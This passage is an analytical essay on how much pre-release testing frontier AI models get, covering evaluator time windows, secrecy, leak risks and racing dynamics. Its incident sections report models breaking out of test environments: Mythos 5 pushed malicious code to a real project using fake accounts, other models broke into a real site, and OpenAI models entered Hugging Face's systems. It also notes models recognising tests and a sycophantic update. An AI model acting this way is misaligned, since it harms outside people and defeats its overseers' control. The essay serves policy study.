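In a supervised lab, visitors try the product while the company's staff watch. Apple used such labs in 2023 to let app developers try the Vision Pro headset before it went on sale. Visitors can find a confusing button this way, but they have only a few hours and may be using an account the company set up. Someone who tried Buzz on such an account would not have seen their own doctor or former boss in the list of contacts. CNET suggested other reasons Google's lab might have missed the privacy problem, such as nobody asking the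 visitors about privacy or engineers dismissing their concerns.

Releasing a product to a small percentage of users works best for catching obvious, fairly common faults. If Apple had first sent iOS 8.0.1 to a random 1 percent of iPhones, the fault would have affected fewer than 400 phones instead of nearly 40,000. A few hundred people without service would have complained quickly enough for Apple to stop the release. A rarer fault could still go undetected, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule.

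This method would have been less useful for Buzz. If Google had given it to a random 1 percent of Gmail users, someone with 50 contacts on Gmail would have had about a 61 percent chance (0.99^50) of finding none of them on Buzz. Most testers would have seen an empty network and had little to complain about. A company can avoid this by releasing the product to everyone at one university or in one town, but then it is again testing on a narrow group of people.

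AI developers can also test a model in public without saying whose it is. On sites such as LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Developers can enter an unreleased model under a code name. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o shortly before its 2024 launch, using the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". The developer gets requests from real people, while competitors can only guess who made the model.

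The votes measure which answer people prefer after a quick look. They won't reveal invented facts that the visitor doesn't check, or bad advice given over several weeks. They can also reward flattery, as users' ratings did before OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025.

Code names also let a developer enter several versions and announce only the best score. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Outsiders who don't know about the other nine versions can't correct for this.

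A developer can also restrict who uses a model without keeping it secret. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, then its most capable model, on 28 October 2026, but at first gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders. It wanted to gather feedback and improve the model's safeguards before a broader release (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). On 10 November, Google opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

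Because Google had announced the model, people outside the selected group could examine some of its results before the wider release. Franzen reported that Carbon gave false answers more often than its predecessor on a test of factual knowledge. Cybersecurity defenders are well suited to testing whether a model helps with attacks, but they are unlikely to use it for homework or medical questions as subscribers do. They also had only 13 days, too short a time to see how people's habits change as they come to rely on a model.

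## How much outside testing do frontier AI models get before release?

Developers usually let a few outside organisations test a frontier AI model for dangerous abilities before release, but do most of the testing themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

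The main outside evaluators have different specialities. METR, an American non-profit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, especially AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio checks whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test for several kinds of risk. Since late 2024, most testing periods disclosed by companies and evaluators have lasted from three working days to three weeks.

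### Reported testing times

The figures below for models up to April 2026 come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who collected them from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so a few errors may remain. The figures for September 2026 onwards come from summaries that METR (2026) published when the models were released.

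| Released | Model | Evaluator | Reported time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Invited experts | About 7 months | From the start of recruitment to release |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Access to one checkpoint |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Invited red-teamers | About 2.5 months | Estimated from dates; several versions |
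| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days, or 3 weeks | Work |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks | Work; access began 4 weeks before release |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Time to evaluate; AISI had an early version |
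| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | Work |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | 1 week | Testing window, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days | Testing |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | 1 week | Testing window |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | Under 12 days | First checkpoint came 12 days before release; no formal assessment |
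| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing of two pre-release checkpoints |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | Access |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | Access |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Findings dated 47 days before release | Early version |

The table may not be typical of the industry, because miclchen left out models whose developers disclosed no testing time. Almost all the rows are for OpenAI and Anthropic. The omitted models may have had a month of outside testing or none.

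The large drop in testing time came in 2024, between GPT-4o and o1, and the periods have since varied without a clear trend. The drop is partly due to a change in the kind of testing. The people who tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o were mostly red-teamers, who look for ways to make a model misbehave, and OpenAI gave GPT-4o's red-teamers several versions during training. METR usually runs a prepared set of tasks near the end of development, which takes less time.

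### Access and work

Evaluators who get a week of access to a model have less than a week to test it. They may spend part of the time connecting their software to the model, and they need time after the last test to read the results. METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release. That testing period included only five weekdays.

OpenAI's system card lists 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR wrote that the work took "only three weeks". These probably describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. For GPT-5, METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August.

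Some companies report hours of work instead. According to Anthropic, a contractor called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours, or about nine working days for one person, attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. The contractor sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards on many different tasks). In four sessions it ended up with a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

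It is hard to know what another 74 hours would have found, but a simple model shows how much time can matter. Suppose a dangerous ability takes an average of 40 working days to discover, with the same chance of discovery every day. The chance of finding it within n days is 1 − (1 − 1/40)^n, which is about 7 percent for three days, 22 percent for ten, 40 percent for twenty, and 96 percent for six months (about 125 working days).

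Setup takes up a larger share of a short testing window. If it takes five days, a 20-day window leaves 15 days for testing and a 10-day window leaves five, so half the access gives a third of the testing time. Evaluators can reduce this loss by preparing tasks in advance or hiring more people, though a larger team can't do much to shorten a test in which the model itself has to work for several days.

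### Which version gets tested

Outsiders often test a checkpoint, a version saved during training, which may differ from the model customers get. For example, METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. In its later, fuller report on Anthropic, METR calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early".

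Early testing gives the developer time to fix what the evaluators find. But training after the test can change how a model behaves. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, and an evaluator who had tested only the earlier version could not have seen this.

Tests on an early checkpoint probably predict what the finished model can do better than how it will behave. Further training usually adds abilities, so if the early version can help design an attack, the finished model probably can too, and it may succeed where the early version failed. But further training can make the model more or less likely to comply when an attacker asks for help.

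Some test versions deliberately differ from the released model. Anthropic gives outside evaluators a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both. A version that rarely refuses is less realistic, but it shows more clearly what someone could get from the model if the safeguards failed.

Outside testers could get more time by testing an early version at length and then repeating a smaller set of tests on the final one. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. Apollo also received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, but they came on 24 and 26 January, so the first gave it only two extra days to prepare.

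### When evaluators cannot reach a conclusion

Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo would have needed to develop new experiments, which it expected to take "a significant amount of time". Apollo is probably the evaluator that Heidari and colleagues described as declining to assess a model because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

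If so, the short window was only part of the problem, because Apollo's existing tests were not informative enough for this model and it had no time to build better ones. An evaluator with a week can run existing tests, but it can't do much about an unexpected result. By declining, Apollo at least avoided suggesting that its preliminary tests had cleared the model.

METR had a related difficulty with Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not establish the limit. METR would have needed more hard tasks to do so, and more days of access would not have helped much until someone had written them.

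METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend from earlier models and a little additional evidence from Anthropic. It also saw the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended research task.

With Mythos 5.1, METR depended on Anthropic even more. Its main evidence was information the company supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. METR supplemented this with its own tests over the 10 business days. In those tests, the model performed below expert level on two tasks that required judgement, which matched what the researcher had said. But METR could not have repeated 212 benchmarks in that time, so it had to take most of the scores on trust.

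### The European standard

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes "at least 20 business days" of outside testing as appropriate for most serious risks and most evaluation methods. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations published the same year, uses the same number but applies it to "substantially novel systems", so a minor update might need less.

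Among the models released since the Code appeared, GPT-5 comes closest to the benchmark of 20 business days, or four weeks. Access began 20 weekdays before the release, and the work took about three weeks. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, half the benchmark, and AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of it.

These shortfalls don't prove that anyone broke the Code. The 20 days are an example of adequate time, not a fixed minimum. They cover designing and analysing the tests as well as running them, and an evaluator can do some of that work before getting access to the model. The figure also applies to evaluation teams in general, so a company could argue that its own staff had enough time even if outside evaluators did not.

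The Code separately requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions. A developer can also skip it after searching early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finding none. In that case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when assessing the risk.

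The safety exception could cover many releases, because developers now update their models often. But a company would have trouble using it for every risk. Anthropic, whose compliance framework covers the Code, said Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It would be odd to call that model as safe as its predecessors in cybersecurity without new tests, and Anthropic did hire outsiders to attack the public version's safeguards.

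### Why are the testing periods so short?

The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing and reported in April 2025 that the company had cut the time for it from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3, which was about to be released. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

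The newspaper's sources blamed OpenAI's desire to release models quickly and stay ahead of its rivals. OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both accounts could be true. An automated test can do in an hour what used to take a person several days, but automation helps least with finding abilities nobody has thought to test for.

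METR had three weeks with o3, so not every tester's time was cut from "months to days". This is consistent with the report, which said only that some testers had less than a week.

A company in a hurry would cut both internal and outside testing, whereas one mainly afraid of leaks would keep outsiders away but let its own staff take their time. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave both its staff and outside groups only days for testing, which points to hurry.

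Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.1 is similar but weaker evidence. The company wrote that its alignment evidence was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5 because employees had used the new model less, but it did not think this changed its conclusions much.

The release dates also suggest a race. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies released new models again on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic's new model, Opus 5.5, came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1. If METR had wanted 20 business days with each Anthropic model, the tests would have had to overlap, or Anthropic would have had to delay a release.

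There is little direct evidence that fear of leaks shortens the tests. None of the companies or evaluators that miclchen quotes gives it as the reason for a short testing period. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround", which sounds like a scheduling problem. Hurel and colleagues reported that security concerns restrict access, but not that these concerns shortened the tests of any particular model.

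OpenAI kept GPT-4 fairly quiet but still let outsiders spend months on it. It began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it announced the model. Leaks may worry developers more now, because the models are worth more and can do more damage. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

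An evaluator with ordinary access adds little to the risk of theft. METR tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 through an API, an online connection that lets users send requests while the model stays on the company's computers. METR could have leaked the models' existence or abilities, but not the models themselves. Fear of theft therefore better explains why evaluators get limited access to a model than why they get little time with it.

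By the standard applied to the earlier cases, secrecy is only a plausible cause of the short testing periods, while there is testimony that competition was a cause. Most of that testimony is anonymous and concerns OpenAI in 2025, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had the same reasons in 2026.

### Testing by the American government

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after their release. It has since signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

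Unlike the FDA, CAISI depends on developers' cooperation, because the agreements are voluntary. Its advantage over a private evaluator is that government staff can have access to classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and can go to prison for leaking secrets.

The public learns much more about CAISI's tests of Chinese models than about its tests of unreleased American ones. In September 2025, CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone could download those models, so it didn't need DeepSeek's permission or help. In 2024, under its old name, CAISI also published joint reports with AISI on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1.

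For later American models, the public often learns about outside testing from a few lines in the developer's system card. CAISI had one week to test Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, and one week to test Opus 4.6. The government therefore had no more time than a non-profit, even though it had classified information and a formal agreement.

CAISI could publish how long it had to test a model, which version it tested and whether it reached a conclusion. These details would not be useful to an attacker or a competitor, and they would let readers tell whether "tested by CAISI" meant two days of testing or two months.

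### Britain loses and regains early access

AISI also tests models by agreement with their developers. Leading companies have let it test models before release since its creation in 2023, and it has often worked with Anthropic. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had changed its defences because of their findings.

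Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests of one of its models. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

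*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that same week. OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity ability "critical", so the Americans were evidently not keeping every powerful model from Britain at that point.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Both companies had already released new models on 22 September. Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

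An unnamed senior official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and the developers were "American companies". The security argument makes some sense for a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, because testing it first lets the US government repair its own systems before anyone else has the model. Neither reason concerns trade secrets, and the official did not accuse AISI of leaking anything.

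On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Reuters, whose story on that report ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), had received no immediate comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. Butcher, also citing The Telegraph, credited private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The published accounts give no American explanation for the change.

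Butcher also wrote that the White House request had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. This may be right, but the press first reported the request 23 days after the model's release, and the reports do not say when the White House made it. Politico wrote more cautiously that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. The senior official did say that testing in America first had been the policy for "every new frontier model", which would mean the policy began before September. But AISI had tested Mythos 5 and Astra, so the policy, if it existed, either allowed British tests after an American review or was not applied consistently.

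Export controls are another possible explanation. Over the summer the US government banned exports of the previous generation of Mythos, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the ban, but Anthropic may have become more careful about giving foreigners access. But the restriction to American organisations cannot be the whole explanation. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), published in eWeek, points out that AISI tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

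An incident in July may also have contributed to AISI's exclusion. While AISI was testing Mythos 5's cyber abilities with internet access, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. But METR and several contractors still tested the next model, including its cyber safeguards, and nobody has publicly connected the pause with the exclusion.

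Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so the reason for the omission remains unknown. American pressure is probably the most likely explanation, given the company's remark about coordinating with the government, but the evidence does not rule out the others. The delay for the models released after the White House request is a better-documented case of security concerns limiting an outside test, but those concerns were the government's, and the evidence for its motive comes from one anonymous official.

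Fable 5.1 went on general release with the same underlying weights as the version with looser safeguards, so researchers at AISI could have tested it like any other customer. But they could not examine the looser version itself, or report a problem in time for Anthropic to fix it before the launch.

Although the White House nominally asked only for a delay, a delay can amount to an exclusion when the whole testing period lasts about two weeks. If a developer has 10 business days before a launch and the US government uses the first seven, AISI gets three, as it did with Opus 4.6. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, or the developer could postpone the launch. Anthropic's next release of this kind after the reported reversal was Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so AISI could have tested it for about four weeks without breaking any American request.

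## When is secrecy a good reason to limit a test?

Secrecy is easiest to defend when a leak would do serious, irreversible harm. A developer can't recall a stolen copy of an AI model the way it can repeat a test it cut short. If the model is good at breaking into computers, a thief who removes its safeguards can use it against hospitals or power companies that had nothing to do with the test. Each outside evaluator adds people, accounts and machines that the developer has to trust, and a failure in any one of them may be enough to let an attacker in. Apple had much less at stake with the iPhone 4, because a leaked photograph would mainly have cost it some sales.

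The need for secrecy supports only limits that reduce the risk of a leak. Keeping evaluators out, for example, does not reduce the risk that a company's own staff will leak its secrets. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres.

### Seven risks of outside access

In their May 2026 report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues sorted the security risks of outside testing into seven categories. They rated each one low, medium or high for each kind of access. A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm and an attack would be much harder without it.

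| Risk | What happens | Access with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy of the model | Reading the model's internals |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Training data |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example to remove its safety controls | Changing the model's internals |
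| Jailbreak | Someone gets past the safeguards | Sending queries; changing the model's internals |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals sensitive information by mistake | Reading the model's internals; training data; evaluation results |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's login details | Computing infrastructure |
| Access persistence | An evaluator's access stays open after the test, and someone exploits it | Changing the model's internals; connected tools; computing infrastructure |

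The risks generally grow as an evaluator gets deeper access to the model. Sending queries is rated high for one risk, reading the internals for two, and changing them for four. The fourth is weaponisation, the use of a model to do real-world harm, which Hurel and colleagues treat as a possible outcome of the other risks.

Even black-box access carries some risk, because someone who sends enough questions can train another model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this. But any customer can try it once a model is on sale, so excluding evaluators would delay such copying by only a few weeks.

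The ratings don't show how likely a leak is. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and some of the threats hypothetical, and many of their real examples did not involve an evaluator. Google's support for the project is another reason for caution, although they argue against blanket restrictions and for protections that fit each test's risk.

Its best example of a leak through outsiders is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta sent the model to approved researchers, and all of it, including the weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta had given the researchers the model files, which an evaluator testing through an API never receives.

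Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March someone stole a key to its account for public models and used up much of the account's credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an opening it had left by mistake. They failed, and METR believes it lost no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses.

### The incidents of summer 2026

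Outside testing can also harm people without any leak. In late July AISI gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network and ran it 122 times with seven models. It let the agents use the internet so they could download tools as a real attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated network.

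AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, but failed because a human maintainer refused the malicious code. AISI wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented real-world harm.

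Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent. That may overstate how often it would start misbehaving on its own, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used.

AISI had not told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise seem impossible within the rules. The mistake was only part of the cause, since some agents with correct instructions broke the rules too. AISI had no system for watching the runs live. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

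Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for developers, meant to keep an exercise off the internet and told the models they were offline, according to OpenAI (2026). But Irregular set up the environment incorrectly, and the invented name of the target company matched a real web address. Some models broke into the real site and reached its database, apparently because they thought it was part of the exercise.

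Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the fault occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Someone who checked 1,000 runs by hand would have had at least a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents connected with Irregular's environment. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which probably made the mistake harder to notice.

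Irregular paused the affected tests, and OpenAI began reviewing how it works with outside testers. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring, changed how it designs tests and resumed most of its evaluations. Its riskiest tests had stopped for about two months, during which Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models.

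These incidents are a good reason to control what a model can reach during a test, but not to exclude outside testers, because developers' own tests can go wrong in the same way. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI lists that incident separately from those involving its outside testers.

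They also don't justify keeping quiet about what happened. AISI had to tell GitHub, which hosted the software project, what its agents had done there before the two organizations could remove what the agents had left behind.

### Safer tests can be less realistic

Testing a model without internet access is safer for people outside the test, but it may miss what the model could do online. Irregular argues that attack scenarios "lose fidelity" without internet access, because real attackers use it. Testers can put copies of useful websites and tools on a sealed network, but a model that needs a tool they didn't copy would look safer than it is.

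Some dangerous behaviour still shows up in simulations. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried, without permission, to tamper with simulated software that other people rely on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI learned this without putting a real project at risk.

A good result is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Even the July incident leaves some doubt, because AISI could not tell how far Mythos 5 believed the people it was deceiving were real.

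AISI no longer allows internet access by default and now requires evaluators to justify it in each case. This seems a reasonable compromise, because many tests don't need a live connection and those that do can be supervised more closely.

### When the finding itself is dangerous

A test can also produce a result that is unsafe to publish. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

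Secrecy harms defenders fairly little in this case, because they can protect themselves without the details. They need to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. But the switch takes time, and an attacker who knew the details could start work at once. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

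Anthropic had been more open when nobody was at risk. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other researchers could study them safely.

Even so, withholding the December findings kept independent cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses were, and people who know only that something is wrong may imagine something worse. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

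The day before the joint statement, the MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, distinguished being careful about disclosure from slowing down research. She supported giving defenders time to respond before a dangerous discovery becomes public. But people trust cryptography after it has survived attacks, and she thought nobody could assume that mathematical discoveries would stay inside one country or a few AI companies.

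The joint statement cites this argument with approval. Everyone involved has some interest in it, since the two companies want to continue their research and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The argument is still strong, because two companies had already found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too and that the secret may not last long.

The companies kept their findings secret, but they did test their models' cryptographic skills. If they had skipped the tests for fear of what they might find, the weaknesses would still have existed and defenders would have had less warning.

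### Can it be safer if rivals know less?

Another argument for secrecy is that if an evaluator reports that an unreleased AI model is very capable, other developers may hurry to catch up and take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically and shows that more information can make a disaster more likely.

In the model, n teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum, µ. The team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

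A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given the others' choices, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team's expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering its safety adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

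If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. With a lead of Δ, the leader sets its level of precautions at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. This is just low enough that the second team would gain nothing by dropping its own precautions to overtake. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if each team knows both.

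A developer that tests its own AI models can't be in the safest case, because it learns a lot about its own capability. Realistically, it can only choose whether rivals know that capability too, and secrecy doesn't always reduce the risk. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when both know everything. Teams that know they are weak but don't know their rivals' capability take large risks, while a leader that knows it is comfortably ahead can be careful.

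Later evidence is also mixed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind and less often when they were ahead. This fits the idea that news of a rival's progress can encourage risk-taking. But the finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the experiment varied only the size of the risk, not what players knew about each other.

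*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a reason to prefer openness. It models companies that have agreed to slow down but whose newest AI stays hidden until they deploy it. The longer it stays hidden, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing is also likely to make developers more secretive, which weakens public debate about the risks.

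The 2013 model also leaves out testing. Its teams know exactly how safe their AI is and lower that safety only by choice, whereas real developers may be wrong about this and so need outside testers. At most, the racing argument supports keeping an unreleased model's capabilities secret. It gives no reason to stop an evaluator from looking for faults, or to hide those faults from people who could be hurt.

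### Weighing a leak against a fault

A developer has to compare the harm an outside test might prevent with the harm it might cause. In an invented case, a new AI model has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault that would do 500 units of harm after release. An outside test with full access would raise the chance of catching the fault from 50 to 90 percent. If the developer can fix any fault it knows about, the test would prevent an expected 0.05 × 0.40 × 500 = 10 units of harm.

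Suppose the test also has a 2 percent chance of causing a leak that would do 300 units of harm, and that it delays the release, which does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm is then 0.02 × 300 + 1 = 7, less than the test's expected benefit of 10, so the test is worth running. If the chance of a leak is 4 percent, the expected harm rises to 13 and the test does more harm than good. Expected harm and benefit are equal at 3 percent.

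The developer could also give evaluators more secure access, which limits what they can see or take away. Suppose such access adds only 25 points of detection but cuts the leak risk to 0.5 percent.

| Test | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, 2% leak risk | 10 | 7 | +3 |
| Full access, 4% leak risk | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Secure access, 0.5% leak risk | 6.25 | 2.5 | +3.75 |

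Secure access is the best of these options, although it finds fewer faults than full access. Full access would be better only if its leak risk were below 1.75 percent. So even when full access is too dangerous, a developer may be wrong to refuse all outside testing.

Nobody knows these numbers well, and the harms fall on different people. Users and bystanders suffer most of the harm from a fault. The developer loses most from a leaked trade secret, but the public may lose more if someone steals a dangerous model. Delay mainly hurts the developer and customers who have to wait. A test that goes wrong can also hurt strangers, as the AISI and Irregular incidents showed, and the table does not include this harm.

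A developer that counts only its own losses can therefore reach the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct. Suppose it would bear a fifth of the harm from a fault, through lawsuits and lost customers, but all of the harm from a leak. Full access at a 2 percent leak risk would give it a benefit of 2 at a cost of 7, and secure access would give it a benefit of 1.25 at a cost of 2.5. It would refuse both, although both are worthwhile for society. It would accept secure access only if it bore at least 40 percent of the harm from a fault.

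If most of the harm from a leak would also fall on other people, the developer may care too little about security too. Suppose it bears a fifth of both kinds of harm and all of the loss from delay. With full access and a 2 percent leak risk, the developer's benefit from the test is 2 and its expected loss from a leak is 1.2. Delay adds a loss of 1, bringing the total to 2.2, so the developer refuses. It could truthfully tell the evaluator that it was worried about leaks, even though it would have allowed the test if there had been no delay.

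## How can outsiders test a system without taking its secrets?

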